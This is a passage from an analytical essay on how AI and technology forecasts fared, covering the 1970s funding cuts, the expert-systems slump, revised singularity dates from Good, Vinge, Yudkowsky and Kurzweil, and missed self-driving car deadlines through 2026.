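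In the United States, different kinds of research lost money for different reasons. Support for neural networks almost disappeared after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a 1969 book proving limits on what simple networks could do. At around the same time, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which required the Defense Department to fund only research with direct military relevance. The department's research agency, DARPA, was a major funder of AI, and some histories say its AI funding fell in about 1973. McCarthy thought the law did lasting harm by pushing laboratories towards short-term projects. He wrote that one institution's earlier work was still famous in 1990, while its later projects had "sunk without a trace".

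### Did broken promises cause the cuts?

The best evidence that failed predictions influenced Lighthill is that he cited them himself, and Lam thinks the wilder predictions clearly put him off. But most of the famous dates had not yet passed by 1973. Simon's ten-year deadline had, but his 1960 forecast that machines would be able to do any work ran until 1980, and Minsky's "generation" ran until the 1990s. Lighthill was objecting more to general exaggeration and poor results than to specific missed deadlines.

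In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) went through Lighthill's and Michie's papers and found other causes. The Science Research Council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer, although it presented his report as independent. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) calls the steer quite strong and says the council was worried about costs. Agar also argues that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. A reviewer with that belief would probably have disliked research on block-stacking robots even if nobody had predicted what it would lead to.

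Edinburgh's internal disputes seem to have mattered too. The encyclopedia article *Lighthill report* lists the high level of discord in the university's AI department as one reason for the review. According to the sociologist James Fleck, quoted by Agar, the department's publicity and its concentration on research also annoyed colleagues elsewhere who had heavy teaching loads. In 1982 Lighthill claimed that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish, partly because Michie had moved to the sidelines. These tensions had little to do with the accuracy of anyone's forecast. Ironically, Agar found that Michie had drawn a map of the field in 1964 that was very similar to Lighthill's, with two main areas and a bridge between them.

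The American evidence fits the usual story even less well. The Mansfield Amendment applied to defence research in general, so AI forecasts can hardly have caused it. Overoptimism may have made AI an easier target once DARPA had to choose what to cut, but showing that would require records of how it decided.

It is also unclear how severe the cuts were. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, accepts that the Mansfield Amendment and the Lighthill report caused difficulties for basic research, but he says the promise of useful applications sustained overall funding, and he calls 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". Danny Hillis, who later designed supercomputers, remembered MIT's laboratory being in "explosive growth" when he visited in 1974. Both were insiders with no obvious reason to invent a boom, but people at laboratories that kept their money are likely to remember the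 decade more fondly than those at British universities that lost it.

Broken promises probably contributed to the British cuts by making Lighthill's case easier to believe, but neither they nor the missed dates fully explain the cuts. A fall in funding is weak evidence that forecasters have lost credibility unless the people who made the decision said so, as Lighthill did.

### The expert-systems slump

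In the 1980s companies invested heavily in expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow task. One of them, R1, prepared computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. AI industry sales grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, but then growth slowed. In *Comments on Martin Lam's article*, Lam cites a *Wall Street Journal* headline from July 1990 about slow growth and "Big Cutbacks".

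This time customers and investors had expected profitable products, not human-level AI, which few people had promised. They could compare what they got with what they had paid. Disappointment is therefore a more natural explanation for this slump than for the cuts of the 1970s, although a headline can't show how much of the slump it caused.

Senior researchers also foresaw the danger. At a panel discussion in 1984, near the height of the boom, Drew McDermott warned that expectations might be too high and that the field must discipline itself to prevent an "AI Winter". He used the phrase as a forecast, and historians later applied it to the 1970s as well. McDermott and his colleagues had learned from the earlier disappointment, but their warning did not prevent another, perhaps because the people selling expert systems had no reason to heed it.

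### Narrower goals, new names and vaguer dates

Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. According to the histories he read, many had learned from the failure of the early forecasts. Moravec made two of the three forecasts from 1971 to 1992 in Muehlhauser's collection, and the AI scientist David Waltz made the other. Both men extrapolated trends in computing power to the point where it would match an estimate for the human brain, so their forecasts relied little on the methods that had disappointed people in the 1960s.

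Most researchers turned to narrower goals. Nilsson says that during the 1970s the field moved from general problem-solving systems to expert programs, partly because general systems had proved very hard to build. This was a reasonable response to the evidence and close to what Lighthill had recommended. The work also got new names. Companies sold "expert systems", and the Alvey programme funded "intelligent knowledge-based systems", a phrase that avoids the term Lighthill had attacked. New names can help people escape a bad reputation, but these also described the programs more accurately. Nobody used them to claim that the old forecasts had come true, so they did not redefine the milestone.

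Simon was an exception. In an interview (Staples 1983, *Computer intelligence*), he still saw "no discernible limits" to what people could program computers to do. This repeats the central belief of 1957 without the ten-year deadline.

McCarthy still gave a date, but an extremely vague one. In 1977 he said that human-level AI needed conceptual breakthroughs and would take "five to 500 years". He was joking about the range, but nobody can schedule a discovery when they don't know what is missing. Vagueness was also not purely a reaction to failure, because the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider was just as vague in 1960, when optimism was high. He wrote that the period before machines could do much thinking alone might last 15 years, or 10, or 500.

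As a forecast, though, McCarthy's range of 1982 to 2477 is not very informative, because he did not say how likely the different parts were. His words fit a median of about 2230, if he thought every year equally likely, or 2027, if he thought AI as likely to take between 5 and 50 years as between 50 and 500. He gave the same range again in 1990, when it ran from 1995 to 2490. That is a slip rate of 1 at both ends, which is consistent for someone waiting for discoveries that could come in any year, but it also means that no critic could have proved him wrong within a lifetime. In the same 1990 essay he offered to bet on a claim that people could check much sooner, that the expert systems of 2010 would owe little to the applied projects of the 1980s and 1990s.

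## Predicted dates for the singularity and their revision

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines more intelligent than people start changing the world faster than people can follow. Vernor Vinge popularised the term, first in a 1983 article that compared the transition to the centre of a black hole, according to the encyclopedia article *Technological singularity*. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, held in Elon University's archive of predictions, he said he chose the word because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

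Most forecasters expect the singularity to begin with an intelligence explosion, an idea that the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who helped found the Singularity Institute in 2000, illustrated the idea with simple arithmetic in *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (2001), an essay he revised for several years. If computing speed doubles every two years while people do the research, and machines as capable as people then take over, the first doubling takes two years. The next takes one year because the researchers now think twice as fast, and the one after that takes six months. The periods keep halving and add up to four years, after which the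 speed would be infinite. This result depends on every doubling needing the same amount of work. If each needed twice as much as the one before, doublings would keep arriving every two years and the speed would never become infinite.

### Good's dates

Muehlhauser quotes a 1959 report in which Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". That gives a central date of 1979 and a range of 1972 to 1989. Good assumed that someone would build the machine within a hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. If he put the probability of that at 60%, his estimate implied only about a 30% chance of the machine by 1979.

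In 1962 I. J. Good guessed 1978, "for what it is worth", and put the cost at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten, but gave no range for the date. In 1965 he wrote only that an ultraintelligent machine was more probable than not before the end of the century. By 1970 his estimate was about 1994, give or take ten years.

Good's predicted date moved 2 years later for each year that passed between 1962 and 1970, but only about 1.4 years later per year (15 years in 11) when measured from his 1959 guess. His 1959 range was too narrow for the passage of time alone to explain even the lower rate. If he thought there was an even chance that the true date fell inside that range, with the remaining probability tailing off on both sides, eleven years without the machine should have moved his central date from 1979 to about 1982. He moved it to 1994, so roughly twelve of the fifteen years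 need another explanation. Slow progress in the 1960s is an obvious candidate, though Muehlhauser quotes no reason from Good.

In 1962, Good guessed that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive in 1978. In 1970, before that forecast could fail, he changed the date to 1994, give or take ten years. No such machine had appeared by 2004. This second failure is more damaging than the first because he had allowed for an error of ten years.

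### Vinge's window

In 1993, Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He knew that AI enthusiasts had been making similar claims for decades. He added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, so that nobody could accuse him of making a forecast whose date kept moving.

The window ending in 2030 is a better test of Vinge's forecast than 2023, which some critics treat as his deadline. The 2023 date applies to having the means to create superhuman intelligence, the part of the forecast that is hardest to grade. If someone creates superhuman intelligence in 2029 with methods that existed in 2023, people arguably did have the means within thirty years. But even with the 2030 test, a judge would have to decide in advance how much enhancement makes a person superhuman, because Vinge also counted other routes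 to superhuman intelligence, such as linking people closely to computers.

Although the window is still open, the years that have passed already count as evidence. If "surprised" means a 5% chance on each side, with the other 90% spread evenly over the 26 years from 2005 to 2030, the probability of reaching the end of 2026 without the event was about 19%. That outcome was about four times as likely under the forecast of a rival who had given it 80%. Someone who still accepts Vinge's original distribution should now put the chance of the event in the next four years at roughly 73%, and should expect to lose a good deal of confidence in that distribution if the event doesn't happen by then. This calculation uses only the absence of the event and leaves out recent advances in AI, which are evidence in Vinge's favour.

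Vinge's later comments did not change the dates. In slides for his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, he asked his audience to assume that computing would keep improving exponentially "for another few decades", then argued that the most important result would be creativity and intellect beyond those of present-day people. He had already written in 1993 that creating human-level intelligence was probably out of reach until hardware matched the brain. He also predicted, correctly, that critics of machine intelligence would "have good press" for a while. Vinge died in 2024, so he can no longer revise the forecast.

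### Yudkowsky's targets and guesses

Yudkowsky published several dates between 1996 and 2001, when he was in his late teens and early twenties. They have different meanings, and critics often mix them up.

| When he wrote | Date | What he meant by it |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 to 2001 | 2021 | The year when trends in computing speed reach an estimate for the human brain |
| 1999 | 2020 | When other researchers would succeed without him |
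| 1999 | 2005 | When he would like to have it done |
| October 1999 | July 2007 | The first test of an AI, in a "hoped-for timeline" |
| January 2000 | 2010, or preferably 2005 | A target for his project |
| 2001 | 2008 or 2010, within a range of 2005 to 2020 | His guess for when his team's AI would take off |

Papworth's *Eliezer S Yudkowsky and Singularity* reproduces the passage from *Staring into the Singularity* that gives the 2021 date. Yudkowsky immediately added that he would like to bring about the singularity sooner. He explained the 2020 and 2005 dates in a reply to a mailing list, which he had also told that a futurist sees possibilities while a "Singularitarian" sees goals. He sketched the 2007 test in *The next 100 months* (1999).

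The 2010 target shows most clearly the difference between a deadline and a forecast. When Yudkowsky announced his plan on 1 January 2000, he gave the date on the assumption that work would start soon. *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) calls 2010 "not the most likely date". He chose it because he feared that someone would use nanotechnology, the engineering of matter atom by atom, to destroy humanity, and he wanted a benevolent superintelligence to exist first. Since 2010 was the date by which the project had to finish, it would be wrong to grade it as a forecast.

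*Boys Who Cried AI* quotes his 2001 guess that the final stage of his team's "seed AI", a program able to improve itself, would go critical "between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". The forecast gave a central estimate and a range, and both were wrong.

By then the date had been moving earlier. In January 2001 a member of the mailing list, Jim Fehlinger, recalled that Yudkowsky's singularity had first been due in 2035, then in 2025, and now in 2008. Yudkowsky's reply was unusually open. He did not dispute the sequence, and he listed his reasons:

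- He believed he had worked out how to build the AI himself on a cluster of ordinary computers, instead of waiting for all humanity to pool its machines.
- He had cut his estimate of the computing power needed by a factor of between a thousand and ten thousand.
- Nanotechnology, and to a lesser extent cognitive science and commercial AI, had advanced faster than he expected.
- He had stopped asking how absurd it was to expect a pension and started asking how soon he would need to act.

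The first three reasons are grounds for expecting an earlier date, and he gave the first the most weight. The last is not evidence about when AI will arrive. Someone deciding how soon to act will look at the early end of the range, so part of the apparent change came from quoting a different point in the same distribution.

Yudkowsky withdrew that prediction less than two years later. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he describes realising in late 2002 that his 1997 proposals would have killed everyone if they had worked. He decided he had to stop and admit "I don't know how to do this yet", although he expected to lose status among AI researchers by doing so. In a companion essay, *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), he gives up the assumption behind his earlier haste, that a superintelligence would be moral simply because it was intelligent. He has also said that readers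 should treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name.

He therefore withdrew the method, the hurry and the moral theory. He kept the goal of creating a superintelligence, provided its builders first learned to make it safe, and he still believed that the event would decide humanity's future. The essay on his folly doesn't discuss the dates. This is strange, because the 2008 date depended mainly on his knowing how to build a superintelligence, and he had just concluded that he didn't. His general disavowal implicitly covers the dates, but he doesn't explain how he got them so wrong.

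Afterwards Yudkowsky mostly avoided numbers. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) he criticised dating AI by comparing computers with the brain, a method he had once used to arrive at 2021. He was reluctant to state probabilities but conceded that his behaviour suggested a median well before 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* mentions one firmer commitment, a not entirely serious bet with the economist Bryan Caplan at even odds on 2030.

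### Kurzweil's fixed dates

Ray Kurzweil has hardly changed his predicted dates. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports his repeated claim that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything a human can do. He expects that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI. The later date dates from his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), and he repeated both in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

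Kurzweil's date of 2045 and Vinge's date of 2030 refer to different events. Vinge's singularity starts once superhuman intelligence exists. Kurzweil's starts later, when machine intelligence greatly exceeds that of all human brains combined, according to an older copy of *Technological singularity*. By Vinge's definition, Kurzweil's date would be 2029 or soon after, close to Vinge's own.

Kurzweil probably treats his dates as consequences of a theory and doesn't re-estimate them. Leaving a date unchanged can be rational if it was thirty years away in 1999, since the early years without AI were no surprise. But he also received a lot of other evidence in that time, some disappointing and some encouraging, and it is very unlikely that all of it cancelled out.

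That theory is his "Law of Accelerating Returns", which is supposed to explain the growing speed of biological evolution, technology and computing. Armstrong and colleagues tested it by imagining small changes to history. A meteor could have delayed complex life by millions of years, and a worse plague could have held back European industry, so a law that fixes the pace of both is almost certainly wrong. They found the claim about computing much more robust, because it is hard to think of a plausible history in which technological civilisation survived the last fifty years without exponential improvement in computers. The 2029 date depends only on that claim and the assumption that enough computing power leads to human-level AI.

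### Two ways to grade the same forecaster

Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contains many predictions for 2009 and 2019. He has put his own accuracy at 86%. Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, quotes the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis's breakdown of this figure. Armstrong and colleagues recruited nine volunteers to grade the 2009 predictions independently, each assessing them in random order.

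| | Kurzweil's count | Independent volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 147 predictions made since the 1990s | 172 statements about 2009 from one book |
| Right | 78% | 27% true, 15% weakly true |
| Right but a year or two late | 8% | Already counted as right if true by 2011 |
| Wrong | 14% | 14% weakly false, 32% false |
| Impossible to classify | None | 11% |

Kurzweil's total is 86%, and the volunteers' is 42%. Lateness can't explain the difference, since both methods allowed a delay of up to two years. Excluding the gradings that volunteers could not classify raises their figure only to 48%. The two assessments covered different material, which may explain a little of the difference, but Kurzweil credited himself with 102 of 108 predictions, or 94%, in an earlier count.

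Most of the gap probably comes from how each side divided and read the predictions. If ten predictions have three parts each, and two parts of every prediction come true, a grader who accepts the general idea will score the forecaster at 100%. One who marks each part separately will give 67%, and one who requires the whole prediction to be right will give zero. The volunteers marked separate statements. Their instructions also stressed that a prediction had to be useful to someone in 1999 planning for the future, not merely impressive in hindsight. Kurzweil graded more generously and added that even his wrong predictions "were not all wrong".

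IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* discusses Kurzweil's prediction that computers would disappear by 2010. This was literally false, as much of his audience had computers in their pockets. A more generous reading is that devices would become smaller, smarter and more popular, which almost anyone could have predicted.

The volunteers' score has its own weaknesses. One volunteer graded all 172 statements, supplying about a third of the 531 gradings, although averaging the results by volunteer changed them by only about one percentage point. A second group of volunteers, whose work was neither blinded nor randomised, was harsher, judging 57% of the statements false or weakly false. Nobody can say exactly what a well-informed rival forecasting in 1999 would have scored. Armstrong and colleagues consider 42% impressive because many of the predictions were specific, and that seems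 fair for a ten-year forecast of technology.

The twenty-year predictions were less accurate. Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with 34 volunteers, who graded 105 statements about 2019. In more than half of their gradings, they judged the statement plainly false.

Kurzweil's self-grading is more worrying than his misses for the dates still to come. A forecaster who believes that 86% of his predictions came true has no reason to change his method or widen his ranges, but one who accepted a figure of 42% would have reason to do both. Armstrong and colleagues therefore advise paying more attention to his model of computing trends than to his personal judgement. Nobody will have to rely on his own grading in 2029, because his bet with Mitch Kapor has written terms and independent judges.

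### How their communities took it

The early audience for these dates was mostly transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. Some noticed immediately when the dates changed. Fehlinger, who would be 83 in 2035, joked that 2025 was a more comfortable target for a baby boomer. When the date moved closer, another member of the audience, Samantha Atkins, rightly asked Yudkowsky where she could find his development plans, funding and staff. There was less to discuss when the dates later passed, because Yudkowsky had already abandoned the project they belonged to.

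Outsiders tracked these predictions poorly. The writer Kevin Kelly collected singularity dates on his blog, The Technium, to support the claim that people predict such events will happen within their own lifetimes. He listed Yudkowsky under 2005, although Yudkowsky's range ran from 2005 to 2020. Kurzweil's mixed record did little harm to his reputation. Bill Gates praised him as the best predictor of AI, and articles about him kept repeating the 86% accuracy figure.

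The most serious complaint that a community had forgotten its predicted dates came in 2022. By then Yudkowsky was warning that AI was almost certain to kill everyone, and many people worried about AI risk gave his opinion special weight. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) argued that they shouldn't, pointing to two clear misses. Yudkowsky had expected AI by about 2010, and in 1999 he had guessed that nanotechnology capable of destroying the world would arrive "no later than 2010". Garfinkel acknowledged that Yudkowsky had written about his early mistakes, but mainly to explain why he had been slow to see the danger of AI. As far as Garfinkel knew, Yudkowsky had never publicly taken the failed dates into account.

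Garfinkel acknowledged that he had deliberately picked bad predictions, that Yudkowsky was only about twenty when he made the oldest ones, and that there was a 50% chance he would later want to correct something in the post. His main charge still holds up. Boys Who Cried AI says that Yudkowsky publicly cited this kind of prediction as an error, but the 2008 essays criticise his plans and ethics, not his timing.

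The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied in the comments that Yudkowsky's general direction had been right. He argued that few others had seen so early that AI might be dangerous, and that people who make no big claims can't have a mixed record. Ngo accepted that Yudkowsky was overconfident, and proposed correcting for it while still giving his overall view a lot of weight. He also thought the community's move towards Yudkowsky's position over the previous decade was better evidence than anything on Garfinkel's list.

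Garfinkel answered that an original thinker can still be a poor source of probabilities. He said the community had already agreed to take AI risk seriously and needed to know whether the risk was nearer 5% or 99%. Another researcher, Rohin Shah, showed why this matters for spending. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, preventing a deadly pandemic makes a lasting difference in only one future out of 10,000. If the figure is below 50%, preventing the pandemic makes a lasting difference in more than half of futures.

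Garfinkel's argument is stronger on dates. The community's shift is weak evidence because Yudkowsky helped create that community, and its members could have moved towards his views because he was persuasive. Ngo's reply is also a version of the off-on-timing defence, and events have only partly followed the path Yudkowsky predicted. AI became powerful, and concern about its risks spread. But in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky pictured a small team making a breakthrough in a basement with little computing power, whereas the actual advances took enormous amounts of computing power and data. His defenders point out that the programs are surprisingly simple, as he expected, and Garfinkel admits that Hanson backed an approach that now looks like a dead end.

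## Missed deadlines for self-driving cars

Company heads have been predicting when self-driving cars would arrive since 2012, and most of the years they named have passed without the promised car. By late 2026, however, people in more than a dozen American cities could hail a driverless taxi. Whether the forecasters were wrong or just too early depends on what kind of car they had promised.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and correct its mistakes. At Level 3 the driver can look away in some conditions but must take over when the car signals. A Level 4 car needs no driver within set limits, such as a mapped part of a city, and must be able to stop safely if something goes wrong. A Level 5 car has no such limits and can go anywhere a person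 could drive.

A car can drive for hours without a mistake and still be Level 2 because its maker relies on a person to catch any mistakes it does make. CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk’s Missed Full Self-Driving Targets Are Even Wilder Than I Remembered* (2026) describes a debate about whether Tesla's software is "effectively" Level 4, in which one reader proposed "Level 2++" as a compromise. A better test is whether the company lets the car drive with nobody watching. Tesla now does this with some of its own taxis, but not with the cars it sells.

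### The promises

Keenable lists promises by Nissan, Ford and Lyft, and *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* includes one by Google's Chris Urmson. Korosec (2015) reported Musk's promise in *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years*.

| Who | When | What | By when | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google | 2012 | Ordinary people can use self-driving cars | 2017 | Google's sister company Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in 2020 |
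| Carlos Ghosn, Nissan | 2013 | Nissan sells self-driving cars | 2020 | Nissan sold only driver assistance |
| Chris Urmson, Google | 2015 | His son never needs a driving licence | About 2019 | No driverless service was open to the public by then |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | 2015 | A car drives itself on any road in any condition | 2017 | Unmet |
| Mark Fields, Ford | 2016 | Cars without pedals work in a ride service | 2021 | Ford never launched them |
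| John Zimmer, Lyft | 2016 | Private car ownership all but ends in major US cities | 2025 | Unmet |
| General Motors (GM) | 2017 | Its subsidiary Cruise runs robotaxis in big cities | 2019 | Cruise opened in San Francisco in 2022 and lost its permits in 2023 |
| Dara Khosrowshahi, Uber | 2018 | Uber has self-driving cars in service | Mid-2019 | Uber gave up its self-driving unit in 2020 |

These forecasts were about different things. Ford specified Level 4, while Musk's "any road" amounts to Level 5. Zimmer predicted how people would behave once the cars existed. Urmson said his team was committed to his date, so it was closer to a target than an expectation. Brin's forecast came true on a lenient reading, because Waymo began giving rides to selected members of the public in 2017, with an employee ready to take the wheel.

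### Musk's moving date

Musk has repeated his forecast more often than anyone else in the industry. This selection leaves out several statements.

| When he spoke | What he expected | By the end of | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Complete autonomy | 2017 | 24 months |
| February 2019 | "Feature-complete" full self-driving | 2019 | 10 months |
| July 2020 | The basic functions of Level 5 | 2020 | 6 months |
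| January 2021 | Driving more reliable than a person's | 2021 | 11 months |
| July 2023 | Full self-driving at Level 4 or 5 | 2023 | 5 months |
| October 2024 | Unsupervised driving in Texas and California | 2025 | 14 months |
| January 2026 | Fully autonomous cars in a quarter to half of the United States | 2026 | 11 months |

Between the first statement and the last, the predicted date moved back nine years over about ten years, a slip rate of 0.9. Musk's dates for robotaxis slipped at a similar rate. In April 2019 he told investors to expect them in 2020, as Dennin reported in *Tesla Autonomy Day*, and in July 2025 he expected them to reach half the US population by the end of that year. That date had slipped five years in six and a quarter, a rate of 0.8. Both figures understate the slippage because the later milestones were easier.

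A slip rate near 1 is hard to defend when the wait is always about a year. If each of the first six deadlines in the table had an independent 50% chance of being met, Musk would have missed all six only one time in 64. He claimed much better odds than 50%, telling a podcast in February 2019 that he was certain. A forecaster who expected a two-year wait in 2015, but was unsure of the chance of success in any given year, could by 2026 have expected another twelve years based only on the years that had passed without success. Tesla's software improved greatly in that time, which justifies a shorter wait, but Musk's dates hardly reflect the misses.

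Elon Musk sometimes acknowledged his missed deadlines. In July 2023 he conceded that he had been wrong before and might be wrong again, and in October 2024 he called himself a little optimistic about timing. Both times, he still gave a date within about a year.

General optimism about schedules only partly explains the missed self-driving deadlines. Hudson Labs graded Musk's predictions about Tesla individually, and of the eleven it lists under self-driving and robotaxis from 2019 to 2021, only one came true on time, the release date of a limited test version. Musk also missed many deadlines for factories and car models, but the Berlin factory opened less than three months late and the Cybertruck arrived about two years late. Tesla already knew how to build factories and cars, but it promised self-driving before it had worked out how to achieve it.

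Musk often added that the launch depended on regulators, as Digital Trends reported in 2019. The defence that this condition was not met fails because Waymo opened a driverless service in Arizona in 2020, so regulators were not blocking such services everywhere. Tesla's software also still needed a person to supervise it, as Hudson Labs points out.

CleanTechnica's *Honest Thinking* (2025) argues that Musk believed his dates and was not lying to raise the share price. According to a March 2021 memo by California's Department of Motor Vehicles, Tesla's director of Autopilot software told officials that Musk's talk of Level 5 by the end of the year did not match engineering reality. Musk may have been sincere, but that would not make him a better forecaster, since he could have asked his own engineers.

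### Narrower goals and expensive exits

Other companies admitted the problem earlier. In 2018 Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, said that self-driving cars would always have some limits on where and when they could drive. He was giving up Level 5 for Level 4, an easier goal for Waymo, but he did so publicly and before Waymo had a large service to defend. In April 2019, two years before Ford's own deadline, its chief executive, Jim Hackett, said that the industry had overestimated how soon self-driving cars would arrive. Cruise announced in July 2019 that it would not launch that year as planned, and it did not set a new date.

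Tesla narrowed its goal with less explanation. In 2019 Musk promised Level 5 cars with no geofence, a boundary that a car may not cross. Tesla's robotaxis now work inside geofences, and in *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion*, Lambert (2026) counted only 34 cars for the whole Houston area.

Several companies left the business altogether:

- Uber transferred its unit to the start-up Aurora in December 2020 and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. One of Uber's test cars had killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.
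- Lyft sold its unit to Toyota for $550 million in 2021.
- Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture Argo AI in October 2022. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion and Volkswagen about €1.9 billion. Ford said that profitable self-driving cars at scale were still a long way off.
- GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company. A Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street in October 2023, and Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report.

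These exits are strong evidence that the companies no longer believed their old schedules, but much weaker evidence about the technology. When GM gave up, Waymo was already providing more than 150,000 paid rides a week, and GM cited growing competition as one of its reasons.

### What "Full Self-Driving" came to mean in law

Tesla began selling an option called "Full Self-Driving Capability" in October 2016. It released a beta version in 2020 and renamed the product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in 2024. In Europe it uses the name "Tesla Assisted Driving". The newer names are more accurate, but Tesla adopted them years after it began selling the option, and some customers had already paid more than $10,000 for it.

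Tesla also described the product differently to different audiences. It told California's regulators that the software was Level 2 while Musk was telling investors that the car would soon drive itself. According to Jalopnik, Tesla's lawyers argued in court that the self-driving part was merely aspirational.

American courts have treated investors' and customers' complaints differently. Investors sued in 2023, alleging that Musk's statements about timing had misled them. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in September 2024 but allowed them to refile. She accepted that some of the statements were "puffery", meaning optimism too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. US securities law also protects many forecasts with proper warnings, even if they turn out badly wrong.

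Customers have got further in court because Tesla also made a claim about the present when it announced in 2016 that every new car already had the hardware needed for full self-driving. A court can test that claim without deciding whether a forecast was reasonable. In 2024 another federal judge in California, Rita Lin, let some of the customers' claims go ahead, and in August 2025 she allowed many California buyers to sue as a group. Neither decision established that Tesla had deceived them.

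In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted an administrative judge's finding that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading, and threatened to suspend Tesla's sales for 30 days unless the company corrected its marketing. Tesla stopped including Autopilot in new cars the following month.

The legal record is therefore a poor guide to how good the forecasts were. Calling a date puffery protects the person who gave it from liability, but it also implies that nobody should have planned around it.

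### Driverless services at the end of 2026

Waymo is the largest American operator. Hong (2026) reported in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* that the company was operating in 15 US cities in October and had provided 15 million rides in 2025. In February 2026 it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week. Hubbard (2026) analysed newer figures from California's regulator, which cover only that state, in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Waymo completed about 357,000 rides a week there in September, 50% more than a year earlier, although the total for the quarter fell by 3%.

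Waymo (2023) announced that it had driven its first million miles without a human driver by early 2023. By October 2026 the total had passed 300 million, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026). Waymo's published comparison with human drivers covers 271 million of those miles, up to June 2026.

| Type of crash | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Reduction |
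|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% |
| Anyone injured | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |
| An airbag deployed | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% |

Waymo made the comparison itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require, and other researchers can download the data. Waymo also adjusted the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Its estimate of human injury crashes includes a correction for unreported ones, and an error in that correction would change the 82% figure. It made no such correction for serious crashes, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are. The human figures exclude freeways, and according to Quartz (2026), the cars stay on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The results are good evidence that Level 4 driving can be safer than human driving in these places, but they are not evidence of how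 the cars would perform on an unmapped mountain road.

Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about ten cars and an employee in each front passenger seat. Musk planned to have 500 cars there by the end of that year. In June 2026, only about 20 were running without supervision, as 刘 (2026) reported in *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！*. Growth has been much faster since then. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, cites an independent tracker's count of more than 1,300 vehicles in December, about 0.13% of the million that Musk promised for 2020.

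Tesla did not say whether the 10 million miles in Kothari's headline include supervised driving. The company's safety record is also harder to assess than Waymo's. Its Austin cars had 17 known crashes between July 2025 and April 2026, all with a safety monitor on board, and two caused minor injuries. In July 2026 Tesla's head of AI claimed "zero notable incidents" in more than 380,000 unsupervised miles, according to Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. At the human crash rate in Waymo's comparison, a driver would be in about 1.4 injury crashes on average over that distance, and would have none about 24% of the time, so the claim is weak evidence of safety even if "notable" covers every injury.

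Chinese companies also run large services. Baidu reported that its Apollo Go service provided 3.1 million driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025 and more than 250,000 a week that October. This made Apollo Go similar in scale to Waymo at the time.

None of this shows that robotaxis are a good business yet. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and several smaller businesses lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hong. Waymo's cars drove almost half of their California miles that quarter without a passenger. An executive of the Chinese operator Pony.ai told 刘's newspaper that the price of the car matters, but so do running costs such as insurance, charging and remote staff.

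### Was only the timing wrong?

The off-on-timing defence works well for Brin. He expected ordinary people to be using self-driving cars within five years, and the first driverless service open to everyone in its area opened after eight. He was less wrong than anyone who said such a service was impossible.

The defence that only the timing was wrong is weaker for Ford and GM, which had promised their own services. Waymo's success shows that their goal was achievable, but they gave up before reaching it. A company that invests billions on the basis of a date can lose the money even if the technology eventually works, so calling the mistake only a matter of timing understates it.

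Waymo's success gives little support to Musk's forecast. He predicted that Tesla's cars would drive themselves anywhere using cameras, and that customers' existing cars would gain this ability through software. Waymo succeeded with laser sensors, detailed maps and limited areas, an approach Musk had rejected. Its results support the general claim that cars can drive themselves, but they are weak evidence for his theory of how. Tesla's unsupervised taxis are better evidence for cameras, though they also operate in limited areas, and customers still have to supervise their own cars. Neither company's results support Zimmer's forecast, because people in major US cities still own cars.

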